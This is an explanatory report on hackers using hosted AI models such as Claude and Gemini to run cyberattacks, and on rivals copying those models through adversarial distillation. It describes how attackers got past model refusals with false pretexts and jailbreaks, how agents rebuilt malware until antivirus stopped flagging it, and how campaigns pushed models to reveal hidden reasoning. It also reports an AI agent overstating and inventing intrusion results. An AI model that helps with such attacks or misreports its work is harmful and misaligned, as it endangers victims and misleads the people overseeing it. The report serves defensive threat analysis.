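# AI-assisted cyberattacks and the copying of commercial AI models by distillation

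## Hosted AI models as tools and as targets

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers keep their most capable AI models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Two groups abuse this access. Hackers, some working for governments and some for money, use the models to prepare and carry out cyberattacks on organisations. Rival AI developers open accounts under false names, send the models millions of requests and train their own models on the answers.

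*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases of AI-assisted hacking and of model copying by distillation. The hackers were a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, tracks as GTG-20006. In line with earlier public reporting, Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments regard as an arm of Russian foreign intelligence. The group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system.

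In the copying case, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. An exchange is one request and its answer. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 850 per account, far more than a person could type but not unusual for a business whose software uses Claude all day. Both cases are Anthropic's allegations, and Reuters (2026) reported them as such in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

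Hackers and the people who copy AI models seem to be mostly different groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), in the February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, saw no state-backed hacking group attack Google's models directly during 2025. The attempts to copy them came from private companies and researchers around the world, who didn't need to break into Google because an ordinary customer account gave them enough access. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Hultquist (2026), the group's chief analyst, expects other companies to face similar copying attempts as they open their own models to customers. The two abuses do overlap somewhat. Both draw on a trade in stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts, and Google's analysts note that an adversary could copy a coding model to use its abilities without the original's restrictions.

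### How a hosted model works

A customer's software uses a hosted model through an API (application programming interface). It sends text to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. The customer never receives the model itself. Because every request passes through the provider's computers under some account, the provider can log it, refuse it or close the account. When a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, anyone can run a copy on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor or block requests.

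Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities are determined by the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while customers use the model. A large model has many billions of them. Stealing the file of weights would give a thief the model itself, but an API account provides only tokens, so a copyist has to train a different set of weights to produce similar ones.

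A developer first pretrains the model by running a very large body of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This takes enormous computing power, and the resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it by making the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts at a task, a test or a judge scores them, and the developer shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

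A stronger model can supply the good answers that fine-tuning needs and the tasks and grading that reinforcement learning needs. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and it is a standard technique. Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, its first disclosure of campaigns against Claude, noted that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation means distilling another company's model without permission, usually in secret and at scale. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce material for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had Claude grade the outputs of its models.

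Many recent models write intermediate text before they answer, called reasoning or chain of thought, in which they try an approach, check it and perhaps drop it. This text is more useful than the answer alone to someone copying the model, because it gives the student model examples of how to break a problem down as well as the solution. Providers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign that tried to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says that its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign sought the same material from Claude, using a fixed instruction in every request to write out its reasoning before the answer.

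An AI model by itself only produces text, but a program can connect it to software tools, creating an agent that can break into computer systems. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. A person sets the goal and steps in occasionally. When hackers use a hosted model, the program and tools run on their machines, while the model runs on the provider's. Much of what the tools find in the victim's network therefore passes through the provider's computers, which is one reason providers can describe some intrusions in such detail.

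### The stages of an attack

Suppose that a criminal group wants money from a supplier of machine parts with sixty employees. Its attack might run as follows.

1. **Reconnaissance.** The group collects staff names and email addresses from public pages and works out which email and remote-access systems the firm uses.
2. **Initial access.** The bookkeeper receives a message that looks like a notice from the firm's email provider and types her password into a false sign-in page. This is phishing.
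3. **Exploitation.** With her account the group reaches a server that the firm has not updated. A flaw in the server's software (a vulnerability) lets the group run its own commands there. The code that takes advantage of the flaw is an exploit. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, security researchers call it a zero-day.
4. **Movement inside the network.** The group finds an administrator's password on the server and uses it to reach the machines that hold technical drawings, customer records and backups. Investigators call this lateral movement.
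5. **Theft or damage.** The group copies the files, encrypts the originals and demands payment. A spy would copy the files too, but leave everything working and try to keep a way back in.

Real attacks are less orderly, because an exploit against an internet-facing server can itself provide the initial access, and a password that gives enough access makes an exploit unnecessary. In one intrusion that roughly fits the second case, GTG-20006 stole credentials for the remote-access system of a North African government technology authority and used them to take over the server that manages the organisation's accounts. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

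Anthropic found that the group used Claude at every stage of its operations. For reconnaissance, the group used AI to identify email and remote-access systems and to build lists of people to deceive. For initial access, AI agents registered web domains, set up the servers behind them and sent the phishing messages. Once inside, the AI ran commands on victims' systems, gathered credentials and moved through networks under the group's direction. It later sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Perhaps most unusually, the AI also helped the group stay hidden. Security products recognise malware (malicious software) partly by features found in earlier malware. When the agents detected that a product had flagged one of the group's programs, they altered and rebuilt the program until the product no longer flagged it. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

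Intrusions into outside systems by AI developers' own agents during tests in 2026 are a separate matter, because no adversary directed them.

### Who produces the evidence

Most of the detailed reports come from the providers. Anthropic gets its leads from automated detection, its enforcement staff, partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Its investigators can then read an account's prompts and Claude's answers, unless Anthropic has agreed with the customer not to keep them. They can also link many accounts to one organisation by comparing internet addresses, payment details and the technical data attached to each request.

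A provider can see only the activity on its own service. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which AI agents carried out several stages of an attack. It conceded in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it could see only Claude usage. If a group also uses a competitor's model, or runs an open-weight model on its own machines, any one company's logs record only part of its activity. Stolen credentials also make attackers harder to identify, because the requests appear under the rightful owner's name. One French-speaking activist hacker ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer.

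The logs are also weaker evidence of success than of intent. An agent's record of an intrusion includes model-generated statements about what it achieved, which can be false. The victim's network provides better evidence of damage. Logs have a similar limit as evidence of copying. Anthropic can count the answers that left its computers, but that count doesn't show whether they were used to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, as Anthropic says, because the training would have happened on Alibaba's computers. Logs can sometimes provide evidence of the training too, if the copier uses the hosted model to help run it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor the training runs.

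Providers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Such cases can show that something happened, but they give little evidence of how often. A broader Anthropic dataset covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It is a better guide to typical misuse, though it still leaves out everyone the company failed to catch. Outsiders also cannot inspect the underlying logs, which matters more in the copying cases because the accuser and the accused compete for the same customers.

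Incident responders, the firms that victims call in after a break-in, can examine the malware, the route through the network and the missing data. They usually cannot see any conversation the attackers had with a model, so they have to infer AI use from what the attackers left behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group, in the May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, inferred it from an exploit for a zero-day that criminals planned to use on a large scale. The code contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of machine-written programs. The analysts concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, and they did not believe that the model was Gemini. Such traces are decent evidence that a model took part, but poor evidence of how much the criminals needed it.

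The strongest cases connect evidence that a group used a model with evidence of the attack itself. Google can collect both because it runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, an incident-response firm. In its February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group it calls UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. There is also some outside support for the GTG-20006 case. That group compromised companies that run guest WiFi in hotels and used them to deliver malware to the guests, a method that Microsoft's investigators had published in July 2026, before Anthropic's report. This makes the break-ins more credible, but the evidence for Claude's role in them still comes only from Anthropic.

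Governments can draw on intercepted communications and informants, but they rarely publish either. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of what they were doing, which no provider could establish from its logs. Readers have to take that judgement largely on trust. The document gives the volume only as billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, whereas Anthropic counts more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months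 after R1 came out. Either the dates are wrong or part of the list refers to later work.

Academic researchers, by contrast, can publish everything, but they study abuse they staged themselves. They can give the same hacking task to people with and without a model, or train a student model on a teacher's answers and measure what it gained. Because they control the conditions, they can identify what caused the difference, which they could not do from logs or forensic traces. But their experiments are less realistic. A practice network has no staff who notice an intruder and react, and a student model trained on a university's budget may behave quite differently from one that a large company trains on a hundred million exchanges.

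## AI in single stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to malware

Most attackers use AI more simply than GTG-20006 did. A person asks a model for help with one stage of an attack, reads the answer and decides what to do next. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, to research a subject or fix a technical problem. By September, Hultquist was willing to assume that every group used AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. His statement is an assumption, but the providers have documented such use by groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia.

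### Researching targets

The attacker gives the model the name of an organisation or a person, and the model summarises public information, such as who works there, who reports to whom and which firms supply it. Anyone could find this with a search engine, but the model saves hours of reading, often in a language the attacker doesn't know.

UNC2970 is a North Korean government group that poses as corporate recruiters to reach people in the defence industry. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that in late 2025 UNC2970 used Gemini to look up major security and defence companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. A fake recruiter needs these details to make an offer believable. Real recruiters look up the same details, and Google's analysts concede that the activity is hard to distinguish from routine professional research.

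Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on individuals, some of them in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google saw no attacks that resulted directly from this research, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The link between research and attack is weaker here than in the UNC6418 case, where the group sent phishing messages to the accounts it had looked up.

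Some requests are much more specific. One attacker tried to learn the make and model of a prominent target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that attackers often collect such details before developing an exploit for a particular machine.

### Phishing

In phishing, the attacker gives the model the target's biography or a rough draft of the message. The model suggests a sender identity, writes the message in the right language and drafts replies if the target answers. The attacker doesn't have to pay a translator, and the messages no longer have the clumsy grammar that many people have learned to treat as a warning.

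The Iranian government-backed group APT42 gave Gemini biographies of its targets and asked for a persona or scenario that would get them to respond. The group often impersonated staff of well-known think tanks, using event invitations or questions about geopolitics as a pretext. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the wider practice "rapport-building phishing". The attacker exchanges several harmless messages with the target and sends the malicious link or file only after gaining the target's trust. Doing this by hand takes a lot of time for each victim, so AI probably helps more here than with a single mass email.

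Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, had used Gemini to write Spanish-language excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. Separately from its use of Gemini, the group made fake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry and used them to persuade targets to install a supposed Zoom component. This software gave the group lasting access to the targets' computers.

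The Russian group GTG-20006 used AI agents to run most of its phishing. It mainly abused the real sign-in process of cloud email services, so victims had no fake sign-in page to notice. According to Anthropic, the group stole email this way from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

Criminals also use AI to build phishing websites. COINBAIT, a phishing kit that Google found in November 2025, imitates a large cryptocurrency exchange and collects its customers' credentials. Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the kit's code, which loaded images from Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written descriptions, and contained wordy log messages that recorded each password attempt. With such a service, criminals can produce a professional-looking site without hiring a web developer. At least some of the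 COINBAIT activity overlaps with UNC5356, a criminal group that also deceives people by text message and telephone.

### Lures hosted on AI platforms

In ClickFix, an older form of deception, the victim copies a malicious command and runs it on their own computer, believing it will fix a problem. In December 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw criminals combine it with the public links that ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok provide for sharing conversations. The criminals had a chatbot write plausible instructions for a common task, such as freeing disk space, and include their command in them. They bought advertisements that led people to the shared conversation. On Macs, the command installed a version of ATOMIC, a program that steals browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents.

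The chatbot adds very little skill here, since anyone could write the instructions. The criminals gain a page on a trusted company's website that looks like neutral advice from an AI. Security software also has more trouble blocking a command that the user runs deliberately with the computer's own tools.

Attackers also exploit programmers' trust in AI tools. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, an account of Google's November 2026 findings, describes attacks by a suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. The group altered a settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that starting the agent also downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access. It then named its access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, presumably so that administrators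 would mistake them for part of a legitimate AI product.

### Writing code and working inside a network

An attacker writing malware gives an AI model broken code, an error message or the documentation for an unfamiliar tool. The model returns corrected code or an explanation. This reduces trial and error and sometimes removes the need for a specialist.

Writing malware may be the most common misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, 67.3% (about 560) had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That share may be too high, because a request for malware is probably easier to catch than a request for a list of a company's managers.

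In August 2025, APT41, a group backed by the Chinese state, asked Gemini for help with code for several tools, including one for controlling infected computers. According to Google, it was probably also APT41 that pasted the documentation of public tools into Gemini in late 2025 and asked for explanations and examples.

The same kind of help is useful after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese group that had obtained access tokens for Amazon's cloud service and asked Gemini how to use them. The group also wanted help with Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many servers. It could already attack Windows networks, and the model helped it apply that experience to systems it didn't know. BASIN CASTLE, another Chinese espionage group, used models for tasks from researching targets to solving problems during an intrusion, according to Financial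 Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026).

Models can also help attackers search data. APT42 tried to build a tool on Gemini that would turn plain-language questions into database queries. It would have let the group's operators look up who owned a telephone number or where a person had travelled without knowing the query language. Google disabled the accounts involved.

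Gemini refused some of these groups' requests, and several groups responded by inventing an innocent purpose. One Chinese group asked about weaknesses in a system it had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. The group then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legitimate hacking competition, and got a useful answer. It later used the same story for phishing and malware. Google's analysts point out that the questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Pretexts don't always work. UNC795, a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week, failed to get it to create prohibited tools.

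Asking an AI model for help can also expose the attacker. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state group, posed as a student with a final project and gave Gemini one of the group's scripts to work on. The script contained the encryption key and the address of the server that controlled the group's malware. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

### Underground services

Criminals who want a model that refuses less often, or who don't want an account in their own name, can buy access on underground forums. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a maturing market on English- and Russian-language forums, with products for phishing, malware and vulnerability research. Almost every notable product offered help with phishing. Many sellers put advertisements in a free version and charge subscribers for image generation or API access.

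The seller of one such product, Xanthorox, advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI built for hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it had no model of its own and ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Its makers used open-source software to connect these products and relied on jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's training to refuse. The group concluded that attackers struggle to develop their own models and depend on established ones. Because Xanthorox depended on Gemini, Google was able to close the accounts and projects it linked to the product.

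Resellers need a steady supply of API keys, and stolen ones cost them little. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used software packages, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their software to multiple AI providers. The group planted a program that steals credentials, and Google's analysts warned that the LiteLLM compromise could expose many AI keys. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a server on which attackers sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

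Some attackers take over a company's whole cloud account instead, a practice known as LLMjacking. SecurityBrief reported a case in which an intruder got in with an exposed access token, switched on the victim's AI services and requested more graphics processors to keep running AI workloads. According to ITPro, UNC6508, a Chinese group that attacked US medical facilities, hosted a model itself on compromised cloud accounts. Only the cloud company or its customer can shut down a model hosted this way.

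Some resellers of AI access also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic found that the group's software also stole customers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

The tools that APT41 wrote with Gemini's help could run without Gemini. In 2025, Google began to find malware that queries a model from the victim's computer and runs the code the model returns.

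Malware that requests its instructions from an AI model while running is harder to detect by signatures, the fixed features (such as a particular sequence of bytes) by which antivirus programs recognise known malware. Ordinary malware carries its malicious instructions in its file, so one signature can match many copies. If the file instead contains a request to a model, the malicious instructions don't exist until the program runs, and the model may write them differently each time.

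PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of real use. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine, whose national computer emergency team had reported it under the name LAMEHUG. It was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen call an AI model in a live operation. The program poses as an image generator while it sends requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The model returns Windows commands that gather information about the computer and copy the user's documents. PROMPTSTEAL runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

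APT28 could easily have written these commands itself, since system administrators use similar ones every day. The model seems to help the group with concealment rather than make up for a lack of skill. It also makes the malware less reliable, because any wrong command it generates will fail.

PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious but less finished. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and it used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus products might not recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. Each rewrite had to preserve the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite, so one bad response could stop the process. When Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025, its author had disabled the self-updating function, and the program could not yet compromise a device or network. Google's analysts did not link it to a known group, though its file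 names resembled those that criminals use to deceive the general public.

The malware HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group found in September 2025 and described in February 2026, uses Gemini only to write the code that downloads and starts a second piece of malware. HONESTCUE then compiles and runs that code in the computer's memory, without saving it as a file that a scanner could examine. Many legitimate programs also download and open files, so the request to Gemini alone gives a classifier little basis for blocking it. Google suspects that the developer is one person or a small group with modest skills, probably still testing the idea. The Record noted that the finding confirmed earlier research by the security company Cato Networks, which had found criminals experimenting with malware of this type.

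Defenders can still detect malware that uses a model to generate code while it runs. The file has to contain the request, a way to reach the model and the code that runs the answer, and analysts can write signatures for those parts. Security software can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying every document on a computer and sending them to an unknown server, regardless of who or what wrote the commands. Even a connection to a model's API can be a clue if nothing on the machine should be using one.

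The API connection also lets the provider intervene. If the provider cancels the malware's API key, every copy that depends on that key can no longer generate code. Google, for example, disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

Attackers have several ways to keep working when an AI provider cancels their API keys or closes their accounts. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor first identified by the security company ESET, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that its operators can send new API keys to infected phones, so they can replace a cancelled key without reinstalling the malware. APT28's PROMPTSTEAL, which uses Qwen, probably relied on stolen keys. Because Qwen's parameters are public, APT28 could also run a copy on its own server. QUIETVAULT, which steals programmers' credentials,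 uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Any requests from those tools would presumably run on the victim's account, so the provider would have no attacker's account to close.

### Rebuilding malware after detection

GTG-20006's agents used Claude to rebuild any malware that security products flagged, but the rebuilt programs did not need Claude to run. The agents placed each new version on disposable servers, from which victims' computers would download it. Anthropic could stop the next rewrite by banning the accounts, but a ban would not disable copies already on victims' machines.

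Defenders used to gain time whenever they published a new signature, because attackers then had to redesign their tools by hand. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can develop them. This applies to signatures and other fixed detections, and much less to software that monitors behaviour. Some of GTG-20006's malware also used a cruder method, freezing security updates on the victim's machine so that new signatures never arrived.

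Suspected Russian attackers have used AI to disguise CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families they deployed against Ukrainian organisations. They surrounded the malicious code with large amounts of harmless filler written by a model. LONGSTREAM, for instance, contains 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. CANFAIL still contains the model's comments identifying certain blocks of code as unused. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks these comments suggest that the attackers deliberately asked for filler.

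### Finding flaws and writing exploits

An attacker can look for vulnerabilities by giving a model a program's source code or the software extracted from a device. The model returns suspected flaws and can write code to test them. This saves much of the slow, specialised reading that vulnerability research requires.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had found its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the vendor and thinks its intervention may have prevented the attack.

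The evidence for AI involvement comes from the exploit itself. Besides the tutorial-like explanations and the invented severity score, Google's analysts pointed to detailed help menus and a textbook style of programming. They also considered the type of flaw, an exception that a developer had written into the program and that contradicted the program's own rule about the second check. Conventional tools feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, or search for known dangerous patterns, but this code neither crashed nor looked dangerous. A language model can sometimes notice that code doesn't do what its developer evidently intended.

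This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but people find such contradictions too. The script's style shows only that a model probably wrote or tidied it, and a person could have found the flaw before asking for the code. Google has high confidence that the attacker used AI for both steps, but the published evidence is much stronger for the writing than for the discovery.

State-backed groups have also used AI to study vulnerabilities. UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert while examining the software of TP-Link devices and a file-transfer system. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google's analysts think the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Other attackers gave a model access to material from more than 85,000 old vulnerability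 reports, collected by the Chinese platform WooYun, to help it look for similar mistakes in new code.

Anthropic observed exploit development more directly, through its own service. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, tracked by Anthropic as GTG-10007 and probably based in Changsha, had Claude search for flaws around the clock. Claude examined a product's software, proposed possible flaws and wrote exploits for them. It tested each exploit on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory and revised it until it worked. The group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its laboratory. A separate search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, some of which may have been false alarms. Anthropic identified only two of the operators as students, although CyberScoop described the operation as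 run by Chinese undergraduates.

The French-speaking activist who ran his campaign on stolen API keys, tracked as GTG-50029, used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit created an administrator account without valid credentials, and Anthropic says it worked on at least four victims' websites.

Attackers can exploit a known flaw if organisations are slow to install the update that fixes it. When a software maker fixes a vulnerability, the difference between the old and new code can reveal where the flaw was. Skilled people have long made such comparisons by hand. According to Hindustan Times, Google found in November 2026 that AI agents can now compare the versions, identify the flaw, write an exploit and test it, which leaves organisations less time to install the update. Google also found a framework called exploit_agent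 that analysed and exploited flaws without human involvement. Google's researchers linked it to activity against French websites, mainly in media, entertainment and education.

Hultquist judged that attackers still mostly target known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Their use of automation changed quickly, however. Help Net Security reported that, as of September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous process against real targets. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a shift from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

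## AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack

Attackers who question a model one prompt at a time have to run the suggested commands themselves and then write the next prompt. An agent framework is a program that automates this loop. The attacker enters a target and a goal, and the program has the model break the goal into small tasks. It gives each task to a separate session of the model, known as a sub-agent, which runs hacking tools and reads the results. The program saves those results in a shared record and prompts the model for the next step.

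The shared record lets the work continue for days, because a new session can read what earlier ones found. It also lets one person attack several organisations at once. People still choose the targets, and they can make the program wait for their approval before a risky step.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that had built a framework around Claude Code to carry out several stages of an attack. Anthropic tracks the group as GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The framework connected Claude to network scanners, password crackers and other open-source security tools. The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. The framework divided the work among sub-agents, giving each a small technical task that looked legitimate on its own.

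The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, which SC Media put at roughly 10 to 17% of the targets. Some press reports overstated the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is otherwise careful, but it begins by saying that at least 30 organisations were breached.

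People made the decisions at four points:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Finding a way in | Mapped systems, found flaws, wrote and tested exploits | Whether to use an exploit |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
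| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

The operator spent little time on these decisions. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and preparing and using an exploit, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first round of spying.

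Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume and timing of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for someone typing. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files and not explaining things to a reader. The estimate doesn't measure how many of the steps succeeded. It also appears to leave out the work of building the framework, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took the most human work. Klein thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI, but he did not consider it fully automatic.

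Claude's mistakes also slowed the group down. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims before acting on them. According to Klein, Claude gave a person its list of a target's systems and did not start the next step until that person had reviewed it.

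### Objections to Anthropic's account

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as internet addresses, domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files that other companies can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that this left defenders with nothing to act on, and that the hackers' techniques were all familiar and already detectable. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know how often people had intervened and which tasks AI had really made faster.

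Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This may well have protected the recipients, but nobody else could check the account.

The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and a list of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose all the evidence. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, as reported in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

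The Chinese state hackers who used Claude probably chose it because it was the better tool. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that they would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house, and suggested that they wanted to be caught, to send Washington a message. But several state-backed groups have used Claude or Gemini for operations they tried hard to keep secret.

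Beaumont is right that the techniques were old, and Anthropic itself reported that the group relied on open-source tools. However, its main claim was that an AI had operated those tools through most of an intrusion, which can be true even if the tools were old. Some researchers interviewed in 2025 also doubted that agents could complete multi-step tasks without human input. Cases from 2026 have considerably weakened this objection, and some of them are easier to check because Anthropic published related internet addresses and domain names.

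### Anthropic's cases from 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found spies, criminals and political activists using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack. Some had written their own frameworks, while others used PentAGI, which anyone can download.

A person in the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 chose each target, but some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access tokens and copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule with nobody involved. The group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It also linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to its own browsers, turned off read receipts so the victims would not notice, and exported their conversations. It targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. After stealing the software for the drone vision system, the group spent several days taking it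 apart and recovered the parts list, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

A criminal group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 gave its agents more freedom. The group is linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. An operator would state a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and the AI would examine the systems, write and run scripts, summarise the results and try again until it finished. The operators often did not understand the networks they were stealing data from. They handled the extortion and sold the data.

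The best-known figures from this case come from different people and different breaches. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. In most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed for that operator, access came from these keys or from a separate supply of stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The app search ran on ten rented servers and used TruffleHog, an existing scanner, so its size is weak evidence of how much AI contributed. Another affiliate broke into a provider of online business software, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 companies. The token theft took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate breach, the group took about three hours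 to go from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems.

The group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a ransom payment. It also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic reports, but does not confirm, the operators' claim that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. The operators got some of their computing for free by using one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

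GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist, worked alone, using sub-agents to examine targets before and after break-ins, review code and check findings from different AI models against each other. The activist tracked 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist stole material including a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some showing people's political opinions. The activist then combined the stolen material with data from older breaches in a search engine on the dark web, where visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

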